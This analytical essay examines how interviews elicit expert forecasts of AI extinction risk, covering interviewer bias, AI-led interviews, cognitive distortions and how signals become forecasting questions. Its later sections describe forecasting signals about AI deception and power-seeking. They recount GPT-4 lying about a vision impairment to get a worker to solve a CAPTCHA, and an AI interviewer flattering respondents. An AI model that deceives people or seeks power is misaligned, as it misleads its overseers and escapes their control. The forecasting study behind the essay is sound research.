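Interviewers can find these rules hard to follow even when they agree with them. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues gave students a ten-minute presentation on good interviewing, then compared six interviews led by students with five led by an AI model. Two assistants checked every question against the guidelines. The students accounted for 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested an answer and 94% of the failures to restate what the respondent had said. Practice would probably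 help more than another presentation. Hubbard and colleagues' interviewers took turns playing interviewer and respondent in a two-hour session, and had to pass a written test on the definitions.

### Experts who won't follow the format

Some of the FRI interviewees didn't do what the interviewer asked. McCaslin and colleagues don't say how many, but they report that most were older professors. These interviews were much harder, and sometimes impossible, to turn into forecasting questions. One interviewee would give only a very wide range even for the baseline.

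Losing these interviews could bias the results. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more skeptical than researchers at leading AI companies that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. If professors are also more likely to reject the format, the finished set of signals will underrepresent their views. The FRI sample already had few skeptics, possibly in part because of its format. Someone who thinks numerical forecasts for 2100 are meaningless objects to the method itself, and a more persistent interviewer won't change that.

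When an expert starts to lecture, the interviewer can listen for a claim about the future and ask what someone would see by 2030 if it were true. This often turns an argument into an event. If the expert still won't give a probability, the interviewer can ask whether the event would make extinction more or less likely, and whether by a lot or a little. The answer won't provide an update factor, but it may still be worth asking other people to rate the event. If this fails, an open-ended interview is a better use of the remaining time than a diagram full of numbers the expert doesn't believe. The project should then report how many interviews ended this way and who led them.

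### Interviews led by language models

A language model can conduct every interview in a project, which removes differences between human interviewers. How standardized the interviews are depends on the design. Geiecke and Jaravel specify the opening question, an outline and general rules, and leave the rest to the model. Guven and colleagues wrote all the main questions and let the model produce only follow-up questions and small changes of wording. The second design suits tree interviews better, because everyone would get the same probability questions. The follow-up questions would still vary, because they depend on the answers and the model's wording is partly random.

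Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to text interviews with a person or a small AI model about how they seek help with their studies. The model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text per interview. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few participants they couldn't rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the model skipped questions. On the first day, the model repeated itself and produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

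Across 20 transcripts, each judged by two raters, trained sociologists considered Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviewer comparable to an average human expert working by text chat. In a separate study of what gives people's lives meaning, participants wrote 142% more words with the AI interviewer than in ordinary text boxes, though more words don't necessarily mean better evidence. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) analyzed 66 AI-led interviews. Participants generally liked them, though some complained about how deeply the AI had probed. The paper warned that neither participants' approval nor a complete set of answers shows that the material is rich or accurate.

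In Wuttke and colleagues' study, the AI broke the guidelines about as often as the students did (72 violations per interview compared with 64), but in different ways. It accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer, although it had followed up well in earlier tests. The researchers suspect that small changes to its instructions caused this. It also praised people's answers, telling one respondent that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". An expert who is praised after describing a dramatic catastrophe may offer another one.

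These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results probably understate what a current system could do. But the participants were mostly students and members of the public, and nobody asked them for conditional probabilities. A professor who resists a human interviewer may simply quit an interview with an AI.

Using a single model also creates a new kind of interviewer effect. If the model tends to ask about alignment whenever an expert mentions an accident, every tree in the project will be biased towards alignment. Three human interviewers would have different habits, so a large difference between their results would be a warning, but there is no such warning when one model brings the same bias to every interview. Companies may also update a model without telling its users, which would change the interviewer partway through a project. Guven and colleagues avoided this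 by running an open model on their own computers, which also kept the conversations private. Privacy would matter to an AI company's employee who is asked to tell a competitor's model about dangers.

Researchers can reveal the effect by randomly assigning experts to two models from different developers, with the same script and fixed versions. They can also test the models beforehand. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on simulated participants and 450 real people, measuring 12 aspects of each interview, including the number of leading and unclear questions. Scores with simulated participants predicted scores with real people well (average correlation 0.86). The simulated participants varied in knowledge, memory and talkativeness, but the researchers left hostile, uncooperative people for future work, so the simulations wouldn't test a model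 on the most difficult interviewees.

For now, a small expert study is safer with a human interviewer assisted by a model. During the call, the model could check that the expert's probabilities are coherent and remind the interviewer which signals the expert should be assuming. Afterwards, it could mark leading questions in the transcript, as Ivey and colleagues' software does for AI interviewers, so the interviewer can avoid them in the next call.

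## How tracing a path can distort an expert's judgment

Even without leading questions, an interview can distort an expert's answers, because the task itself affects how people think. For most of an hour, the expert imagines one route to human extinction in more and more detail and puts probabilities on it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that imagining, explaining or elaborating an event can change how likely people think it is, but they mostly studied students and asked about topics like elections, football and cars. The FRI researchers noticed some similar problems in their own project but ran no experiments on their interview technique, so the evidence for some distortions comes entirely from other settings.

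| Possible distortion | Evidence from the FRI project | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Experts name dramatic, unlikely events | The researchers' impression | Students listing words |
| A detailed story seems more probable than its outcome alone | Incoherent first answers in surveys | Students and professional forecasters |
| Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier | Two raised baselines, with other possible causes | Students and political experts |
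| People forget routes that aren't in the diagram | None | Students and car mechanics |
| Asking only for bad news, or always starting with the earliest date, tilts the answers | None | Students |

### Dramatic events and likely ones

McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of likelier but duller ones. They thought their technique might have encouraged this. One likely reason is that the interviewers' main question was which event would most increase the expert's probability of extinction. Rare events can raise that probability more than likely ones, so an expert who takes the question literally will look for rare events.

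Brainstorming under time pressure may add to the problem, because people think of some kinds of example much more easily than others. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Some listed words ending in "ing", and others listed words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word in the first category also belongs to the second, but students listed an average of 6.4 words in the first and 2.9 in the second. Other students estimated how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, and their median estimates were 13.4 for the first category and 4.7 for the second.

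An expert with five or ten minutes to think may likewise think of an engineered pandemic before a gradual decline in safety testing, and may overestimate the pandemic's probability because it came to mind easily. This is plausible, but listing words is a very different task from forecasting, and the FRI researchers gave no figures for how often their interviewees chose dramatic events.

The finished questions can't supply those figures either. Superforecasters gave the 2030 questions they rated an average probability of 30%, but this may overstate how probable the experts' original events were, because the question writers had sometimes altered a question to make the event more probable, usually by removing conditions. Transcripts are more useful. One sign of distortion is a series of probabilities just above the 10% threshold. Another is an event that grows during the brainstorming, as when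 an expert raises a thousand deaths to a million for fear that a thousand won't impress anyone.

The interviewer can correct for this by first asking the expert for a few developments they consider about as likely as not, then asking which would be most worrying. A less dramatic event can be the better signal, even if it would raise the risk less, because it is much more likely to happen.

The extra question takes a few minutes, and it shouldn't replace the original one. The question superforecasters rated most informative was whether AI would kill more than a million people and the world would respond ineffectively, though one person's strong opinion accounted for much of that rating. On average, the superforecasters gave this event only a 6% chance, so an interviewer who asked only about likely events would never have heard of it.

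### Stories that seem more probable than their endings

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, but often makes it more convincing. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. The students had to say whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second answer, which can't be right, because anyone who fits the second description also fits the first.

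The connection between age and heart attacks seems to have caused many of these mistakes. When the second description instead combined Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% of a new group chose it. Signals in a conditional tree are usually strongly connected to extinction, because experts choose signals that make it easier to believe.

Professional forecasters made this error too. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, for the probabilities of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability of an outcome, and the other the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. A similar study of 245 students included a question about floods. The table gives the geometric means.

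| Outcome in 1983 | Possible cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

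Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. The first probability is higher, and it anchors their estimate of the second. An interviewer using a tree asks for this kind of conditional probability at every node.

Different people answered the two versions, so part of the gap could reflect new information instead of bad logic. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland may have learned something from the question. But that forecaster should then also raise the probability of a suspension from any cause to at least the same level. Likewise, an expert who thinks of a convincing new route to extinction during an interview should reconsider their baseline probability of extinction.

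The incoherent first answers in FRI's surveys had the same flaw, since they implied that an event and extinction together were more probable than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues call this an example of the conjunction fallacy. These forecasters answered in writing, and many had about 20 minutes for each question. Experts who answer aloud within a few seconds will probably do no better.

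The fallacy can also make a signal itself seem more likely than it is. One FRI interviewee's signal for 2030 had three parts: an AI system with unrestricted internet access would largely run the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange, no regulations would govern the alignment of such a system, and the next company would be far behind. If the three parts were equally likely, each would need about a 46% chance, given the parts before it, for the signal to reach the 10% threshold. Nobody asked the interviewee for these numbers, and the question writers never finished any version of the question.

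In a transcript, the fallacy may show up when an expert keeps adding details to a scenario but leaves its probability the same or raises it. *Burdensome Details*, an online essay that discusses the Istanbul study, advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and" and to cut the probability by a factor of at least four. A fixed discount is too crude, because the forecasters' estimate with Poland was 3.4 times their estimate without it, while the ratio in the oil question was 1.6.

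Asking about the parts one at a time is better. The interviewer can ask how likely it is that an AI runs the most profitable company, then how likely it is that no regulations apply if this happens, and multiply the answers. Each "and" adds a question, and the result can be too low if the expert forgets that the parts tend to occur together.

An interviewer could also ask about frequencies, such as in how many of 1,000 possible futures the event happens. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for percentages of a group may not be enough. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men surveyed fitted each description, 65% still made the mistake. Possible futures are also harder to picture than men in a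 survey.

Experts may resist the correction if they like the story. Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students two arguments about a betting game with a die, and 76% chose the logically correct argument. A similar argument was much less effective in a problem about a fictional woman whose description matched the more detailed answer.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl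 game, but didn't affect their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event answered no differently from those who only imagined it.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and argued that people temporarily assume the event is true and judge how well it fits the evidence, neglecting the alternatives as they do so. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat something as true will strengthen their belief in it. The tree interview includes such a task, because the expert has to suppose at the second node that the first signal has occurred, and at the third that the first two have.

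*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites an experiment in which people remained more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. An expert who rates questions soon after an interview may therefore still be influenced by the path they described.

The closest evidence about experts comes from exercises that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later worked on the FRI study, described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one, people worked through ways that Canada might break up. According to *Mind Wide Open*, an online essay about the book, the exercises made people less accurate by leading them to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The effect was strongest among specialists in the topic who were "foxes", meaning people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who have one big theory, had a habit of dismissing odd scenarios, which protected them.

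This is awkward for interviewers, because an open-minded specialist is normally the ideal person to interview. Whatever made some professors unwilling to follow FRI's format may also have made them harder to mislead. On the other hand, raising the probability of a change always looks like a mistake if the change doesn't happen. If Quebec had left Canada, the people who took the scenarios seriously might have looked wise.

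A transcript may show the expert starting to say "will" instead of "would", or defending a scenario that they first offered as one possibility among several. To measure the effect of the discussion, the interviewer can ask for a quick probability as soon as the expert mentions an event and again after they have discussed it, and record both answers. This takes less than a minute per node. Anchoring will probably keep the second answer too close to the first, so a small difference doesn't prove that the discussion had no effect.

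### Did anyone's baseline change?

FRI's interviewers asked for the baseline only once, so the interviews can't show whether tracing a path raised it. The only direct hint comes from the later survey, in which seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of four signals. Two of them had raised their baselines since the main survey in July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs.

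McCaslin and colleagues suggest that thinking through the scenarios may have caused the two increases, but the events of the intervening months may also have caused them. The forecasters answered the later survey between February and May 2024, after plenty of AI news. No comparison group followed the news but skipped the scenarios, so we can't separate the two explanations.

The task also differed from an interview in ways that should have reduced distortion. The forecasters considered futures in which none of the signals occurred as well as futures in which all of them did. Their probabilities for the sixteen combinations had to add up to 100%, and they could see the overall risk their answers implied. A forecaster who had casually said 1% and then saw that their detailed answers implied a much higher risk may have been right to raise the first number.

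The published averages make the change look larger than it was. The superforecasters' average rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in the later one, but the two revisions add up to only 3.5 percentage points, or half a point per person. Even if the one forecaster who skipped the later survey had answered 0% in the main survey, the revisions would bring the average to only about 0.79%. The rest of the increase must come from how the researchers calculated the later average. They averaged the probability of each combination and the risk it implied separately, then multiplied the averages, which gives a different result from averaging each person's overall risk.

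The survey at the Harvard talk on extinction from AI gives a clearer before-and-after comparison, though of a different activity. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports, the 89 participants answered the same questions before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The people who knew least about the subject changed the most:

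| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This offers only limited reassurance about expert interviews, because the event tested how people respond to someone else's arguments more than how imagining a scenario themselves affects them. The speaker, Nate Soares, heads an organization that warns of extinction from AI and co-wrote the report on the survey. The moderator raised counterarguments, but attendees may still have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They had also chosen to attend, and the question assumed unimpeded AI development.

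The experts at Harvard had probably heard Soares's arguments before, which would explain why they didn't raise their estimates. A scenario that an expert invents during an interview is new to them and may have more effect, as Tetlock's exercises suggest. Many FRI interviewees also seemed unsure of their baselines. Most had thought a great deal about extinction from AI, but had spent less time working out a precise probability for 2100. An uncertain number is probably easier to shift than a settled one. The Harvard survey can't confirm this, because it included only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers.

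### Routes that aren't in the diagram

The standard interview produces a picture of one path, which stays on the screen while the expert answers. The screen doesn't show the other paths to extinction, although they may account for most of the expert's estimate of the total risk.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), studied what happens when a diagram leaves things out. They showed experienced mechanics a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three branches missing. They should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems", but they gave that category only about half as many failures as it should have had.

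People who knew less about cars did worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same problem, also found that people with more knowledge were less biased but still didn't adjust enough. AI experts will probably notice some of the missing routes too. But they have less to remind them of what is missing than a mechanic does, because a mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start and nobody has seen an extinction caused by AI.

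Fischhoff and colleagues also found that dividing one branch into two increased the total weight people gave it. An expert might therefore give "AI helps someone break into a weapons system" and "AI helps someone design a pandemic virus" a higher total probability than a single event that covers both. Interviewers who want to compare trees should try to divide events the same way each time.

Tversky and Kahneman described how scenarios also tend to make people underestimate the probability that a plan will fail. It is easy to imagine a series of likely steps succeeding, but the plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Extinction could also come about in many unlikely ways, and a diagram of one path leaves out the others.

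The problem may not show up in a transcript unless the interviewer asks what the risk would be without the signal. Lena, the invented expert with a 10% baseline, gave an AI escape a 30% chance and said it would raise the risk to 25%. Those answers imply a 3.6% risk without an escape. If she instead says "about 1%" when asked directly, her answers imply an overall risk of only 8.2%. The missing 1.8 points may belong to routes she considered when she gave the baseline but has since forgotten.

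An empty branch labelled "some other way" would help a little, but the mechanics had such a branch and still gave it too little weight. The interviewer should ask the expert to name two other routes to extinction and write them next to the path. The interviewer can also ask in how many of 100 futures that end in extinction the signal would have occurred first. Lena's original answers imply 75, because the escape accounts for 7.5 of her 10 percentage points. If she says 40, she should look at her numbers again. These questions take two or three minutes per node, and some experts will find it confusing to reason backward from extinction.

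### Asking only for bad news

FRI's interviewers asked for signs of rising risk unless an expert started with a very high probability or reached one after the early nodes. McCaslin and colleagues admit they had no very principled reasons for this default or for departing from it.

The direction affects what people search for in their memories, though logically it shouldn't matter much, because the absence of an alarming event is reassuring. Hirt and Markman gave students information about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, including their answers to a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. The researchers had balanced the answers to show no relationship between taking risks and success. Some students had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why it might make no difference. Some explained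 two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group explained none. All 307 students then gave their own opinion of the relationship, from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), and said how confident they were.

| What the students explained | Average opinion | Average confidence (1–13) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Why it makes no difference | 8.1 | 8.0 |
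| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Two of the three | 8.2 to 8.9 | 7.6 to 8.3 |

Students who explained only a positive or only a negative relationship shifted strongly towards it. Explaining a second possibility removed the bias, whichever two they explained. Confidence hardly differed between groups, so an expert who has considered only one side may sound just as sure as one who has considered both. Certainty is a poor guide to accuracy in general. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite studies in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they were absolutely certain of their answers.

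An FRI interview resembled the task of explaining one side, except that the expert did it up to three times in a row. The clearest sign of this one-sidedness in a transcript is an expert who never mentions a reason why things might go well, or who mentions one and gets no follow-up question. Such an expert is not necessarily a pessimist, because the interviewer may not have asked about those reasons.

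Changing the direction of the question for some experts also makes answers harder to compare. The interviewers did this mainly for people with high probabilities, so the most worried experts were the most likely to get a different question. The hopeful signals in the FRI set include a clever way around the alignment problem and major progress in understanding how AI models work. If worried experts name such breakthroughs and less worried ones name accidents, the difference could reflect their beliefs or only the direction of the question.

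The thorough remedy is to ask every expert for one alarming and one reassuring signal for the first date, choosing at random which to ask for first. Asking for the second signal takes about as long as asking for a third node. A quicker option is to ask after each signal why the event might turn out to be less worrying than it seems. This takes a minute, but the expert gives only a reason, not a new signal.

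The FRI interviewers also always started with the earliest date and worked forward. The guide says that starting with the latest date would probably produce quite different answers, and recommends testing it. When an expert works forward, the first signal limits what comes next. Someone who begins with an AI escape in 2030 will describe a 2050 in which that has happened, and may never mention a danger that could arise without it. Working backward would let the expert start with whatever they fear most and look for its precursors, but they would then spend the whole interview imagining a world close to catastrophe.

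Research on explanations gives little guidance about which order is better. Hirt and Markman found that it made no difference which possibility students explained first. But *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an earlier firefighter experiment in which people who explained both sides still somewhat favored the one they had explained first. Neither study varied the order of dates. A project could try both orders, with half the experts starting from the earliest date and half from the latest. Even 24 interviews might show whether the order affects the kinds of event experts name. Experts who start from the latest date should still give their probabilities from the earliest date forward, because each probability is conditional on the earlier signals having occurred.

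### When alternatives help

An expert who has described a catastrophe can regain some balance by describing a different outcome, which doesn't have to be a utopia. In the firefighter experiment, explaining why risk-taking makes no difference worked as well as explaining the opposite relationship. But Hirt and Markman's third experiment suggested that the alternative has to seem plausible. For an AI expert, a plausible alternative might be a future in which progress slows or an early accident leads to strict regulation.

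The second explanation undid the effect of the first, but it only brought students back to roughly the same opinion as the control group. This result doesn't show that considering alternatives makes people more accurate than if they had never done the exercise. The data contained no relationship, and even the control group saw a positive one.

Tetlock's exercises also involved alternatives, but the exercises made people less accurate, possibly because people who judge scenarios one at a time can raise the probability of all of them. On the firefighter scale, by contrast, a student who moved towards one relationship had to move away from the opposite one. Interviewers who ask for several futures should therefore have the expert divide 100% among them, including a share for all other outcomes, as FRI did in its survey of combinations.

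Coming up with several good explanations can also make people complacent. Litchfield and Fan described a fast-food manager whose employees kept stealing food, and asked people for either one explanation or more than one. Being asked for more than one made people more willing to delay acting while they looked for information. But it could also make them feel that their explanations were good enough and they didn't need more data. An expert who has described one alarming future and one hopeful one might feel that nothing else needs considering.

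Many of the experts FRI interviewed said the format made them think in new ways and produce ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. This matters a great deal for a method meant to find signals, though it doesn't show that the experts' probability estimates improved. Tversky and Kahneman similarly considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to assess probabilities can be highly misleading.

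Interviewers can therefore leave the brainstorming fairly free and focus their checks on the numbers. With two nodes, it would take perhaps five to ten minutes to ask about the parts of each signal separately, name other routes and repeat the baseline. Adding a reassuring signal would take the time available for a third node, which would be a good trade for most projects.

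## Turning answers into questions that can be settled

One FRI interviewee's warning signal for 2037 was AI "enthralling and directing the actions of" tens of thousands of people. An expert can give a probability for this, but two people looking back from 2037 could easily disagree about whether it had happened. The writing team turned it into a question that can resolve "yes" in more than one way. One way is for a survey to find that at least 2% of Americans strongly agree that they rely on an AI's advice for nearly every important decision, and that it knows what is best for them. Anyone with the survey results can settle that, but it differs from the original signal. The threshold is about five million American adults instead of tens of thousands of people, taking advice is not the same as being enthralled, and the deadline moved from 2037 to 2050.

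### Why a separate team wrote the questions

McCaslin and colleagues had a team write the detailed conditions because they thought doing so was a poor use of interview time, and few of the experts had much practice at it. It also takes a different skill, because the writer has to imagine how an event could meet the conditions without being alarming in the way the expert had in mind. But the writer works from notes and must guess at details the expert could have supplied in seconds, such as whether an accident during testing counts.

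The team's template had the writer compare several drafts of each question on how much of the original idea they kept, how efficiently they did so, how they could give a wrong answer, how easy they would be to settle and how much effort they would demand of forecasters. Here is how the comparison might look for an invented signal, "leading AI companies give up safety testing by 2030":

| Draft version | False positive: "yes" without the event | False negative: the event without a "yes" | Ease of settling |
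|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the top five companies announce that they have stopped testing | They stop because a government agency has taken over the tests | They stop quietly | Easy |
| Two of the top five release a major model without publishing test results | They test the model but keep the results secret | They publish the results of a token test | Easy |
| Most safety staff at two of the top five say in a survey that testing has ended | Staff exaggerate because they are unhappy | Staff are afraid to answer honestly | Hard, because the companies could block the survey |

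A writer could join the announcement and the missing results with OR. The question would then cover more cases but take longer to read, and forecasters in the study's first screening had only about a minute per question, barely enough to read the longest ones.

The writer and a reviewer then chose a version, subject to the interviewer's approval. They spelled out its conditions in a summary that they could send to the expert for comment.

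### Making a signal likelier

The team wanted to keep the expert's meaning and also wanted forecasters to learn as much as possible from the answer, but these aims sometimes conflicted. They adjusted thresholds or removed conditions when a "yes" or a "no" seemed too certain to be informative. McCaslin and colleagues describe the changes made to raise a question's probability as slight, and say these changes usually made the question simpler too.

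Some of the published questions differ greatly from what the experts said. One expert would have been alarmed if the heads of safety at four leading organizations gave a 95% chance that an AGI built with existing methods would cause extinction. The final text requires only a median answer above 50%. Another expert imagined a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and others to cooperate closely on alignment. The final text requires an international body with a $20 million budget, but no disaster. The question about a "QAnon-like" president also settles as "yes" if public trust in two of journalism, government and science falls below 10%, whoever is president.

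The question about extinction-level pathogens changed less obviously. The expert's signal was about what small groups could make by 2030, but the final question is about what a panel of scientists believes in 2030. For a "yes", at least 60% of the panel must think that such a pathogen is possible or probably will be within 70 years, and at least 30% must think that someone could probably make it for under $5 million in that time. So the answer could be "yes" in 2030 even if the scientists don't expect such a pathogen to be possible until close to 2100.

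The changes sometimes made a signal less likely rather than more. One expert's signal was that AI would double the rate of economic growth, which for a rich country might mean going from 2% a year to 4%. The team's version requires growth of more than 15% in one year.

After any such change, the expert's estimates from the interview no longer apply, because they were for the original event. If a writer loosens a signal until its probability rises from 10% to 40%, for example, the largest possible update factor falls from 10 to 2.5. The looser version may still be the better question, because forecasters are more likely to learn something from it, but the only way to get estimates for it is to ask the expert again. With two or three signals per expert, a short email would do.

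### Three signals before and after

The labels CX30, ZD30 and ZA50 are the study's own. The last two digits give the year.

| Signal | What the expert described | What would settle it as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | AI locks many people out of an important part of their lives, as a blacklist might. This does significant harm, and the response is inadequate. | AI systems impose at least one of five large restrictions, on money, voting, movement, internet access, or housing and jobs. |
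| Deceptive AI (ZD30) | An AI system in use does something bad or deceptive, and an investigation finds that it was not a mistake. | An inquiry finds that a system from a top-three lab may have deceived its developers or the organization that put it into service, **or** a panel finds that such a system hid its plans while doing at least $10,000 of damage, **or** a top lab publicly reports deceptive behavior in a leading model of its own. |
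| Power-seeking AI (ZA50) | An AI's power-seeking leads to conflicts that make people shut it down. | Developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million, after it has shown at least one of seven behaviors, such as hacking or trying to manipulate people. |

CX30 gained the most precision. Its criteria are met if AI systems do any of the following in one country: keep 1% of people from their money for a year; freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP for a year; keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy; restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months; restrict internet access for more than 10% for three months; or legally bar more than 5% from certain housing or jobs for a year. It also includes real cases for scale, such as the 81,000 people on the American No Fly List in 2016.

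Mundane events could make CX30 come true. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 because of possible financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, that is more than 1% of the population. CX30 could have come true if fraud-detection software had made the decisions and the freezes had lasted a year. A country that used AI to estimate people's ages and keep children off social media might also qualify. But software that wrongly cancelled the pensions of a tenth of the population would not, because pensions are not on the list.

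The final text also leaves out the harm and the inadequate response. The response may have been much of what worried the expert, since a society that notices the problem and fixes it looks safer than one that notices and does little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some forecasters in a later study expected warning events to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. These forecasters might even see less risk if CX30 happened and drew a strong response.

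The expert described conflicts that cause people to shut a system down, but the final text of ZA50 only requires the shutdown to come *after* the behavior. Companies routinely retire old models, so retiring one that had once tried to manipulate a tester might count. The $5 million threshold doesn't help much. The writers noted an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system, cost $35 million in 2017, and by 2050 a $5 million system may be trivial. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in autumn 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, is a borderline case because a temporary halt is not clearly an attempt to disable or destroy the model.

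### Has the deception signal already occurred?

The expert who proposed ZD30 seems to have imagined something like a plane crash investigation. A system in everyday use does harm, and investigators look for a fault but conclude that the system did what it meant to do. Two parts of the final text keep some of this, but the part about a public report from a lab requires no harm, no investigation and no use outside a laboratory. McCaslin and colleagues' one-line summary of the question begins "After a costly incident", although a lab could satisfy the full text without any incident.

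Such a report arguably existed before anyone rated the question. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, then its leading model, described a test in which the model tried to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Four months later, the superforecasters gave ZD30 an average probability of 32%, so they evidently did not think it had already come true.

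Read literally, ZD30 has probably been true all along, because its text covers "deceptive" behavior in general "or something equivalent", doesn't exclude tests and has no start date. A strict judge could still object that the false claim was about what the model was, not about its goals, or that testers had set up the situation.

A more recent case is closer to what the expert described. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had not caught these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model. The behavior was unwanted and occurred in real use. It would meet the part of ZD30 about inquiries if the company's analysis concluded that the model might have concealed something from its developers, even passively. The expert's version would also require the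 analysis to show that the behavior was not a mistake, and new kinds of failure alone do not show that.

### What to do when a signal comes early

Suppose that an expert with a baseline of 10% gives an event a 20% chance and says that it would raise the risk to 25%. The risk without the event is then 6.25%. A writer turns the event into a question that is much easier to satisfy, and the question settles as "yes". If only one in four such answers means that the event the expert had in mind has really happened, and the answer reveals nothing else, the new estimate should be

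0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 6.25% = 10.9%

The update factor is 1.09, not 2.5, so anyone who applied the expert's 25% would be badly misled. This would probably happen when the question had been satisfied without the real event, because the easiest ways to satisfy a question tend to come first. If the real event clearly hasn't happened, the estimate should stay at about 10%. It shouldn't fall to 6.25%, because the event may still happen before the deadline.

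The experts who later rated ZD30 seem to have read it as an easy question. They gave it a 66% chance and an average update factor of only 1.1. Their numbers, unlike the original expert's, can be used with the final text.

A project can prepare for this by publishing the expert's own words next to every question and checking the answer against both when it arrives. It can also write two versions of an important signal. For deception, the broad version could count any public report of it by a lab. The narrow version could require serious harm outside a test and an independent finding that the system had misled people in order to cause it. The number of years between the two answers would also be informative. Before anyone makes a forecast, someone should spend half an hour trying to prove that the event has already happened.

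### The public versions

In August 2024, FRI posted CX30, ZA50 and two other questions, but not ZD30, on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (where people bet play money). Few people answered. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters on Metaculus in January 2025 and five on Manifold in December 2025. The versions of ZA50 had 12 on Metaculus in October 2024 and eight on Manifold in May 2025.

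| Average or site probability | FRI's experts | FRI's superforecasters | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 | 37% | 16% | 7.9% | 34% |
| ZA50 | 54% | 38% | 70% | 66% |

The wording may explain part of the disagreement about CX30. One Manifold user commented that most people would take "administrative disempowerment" to mean something like an AI taking over a national government, which is far from the listed criteria. Someone who forecasts from the title will therefore give a much lower number than someone who reads the thresholds. The Manifold text also omits the study's requirement that an AI system freezing people's money belong to or work for an organization in the same country, so a foreign attacker's AI would count too.

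FRI also asked the public how likely extinction would be with and without each signal, which could have been very useful. But Manifold's version of these conditional questions had attracted only two traders by May 2026. The prices implied a 34% chance of extinction with CX30 and 8% without it, and 45% with ZA50 and 13% without it. Weighting these by Manifold's probabilities for the signals gives an overall extinction risk of about 17% using CX30 and 34% using ZA50, though the two should be equal. The prices come from different dates, but with so few traders they would be unreliable even if they didn't. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that complex, technical questions would attract fewer forecasters.

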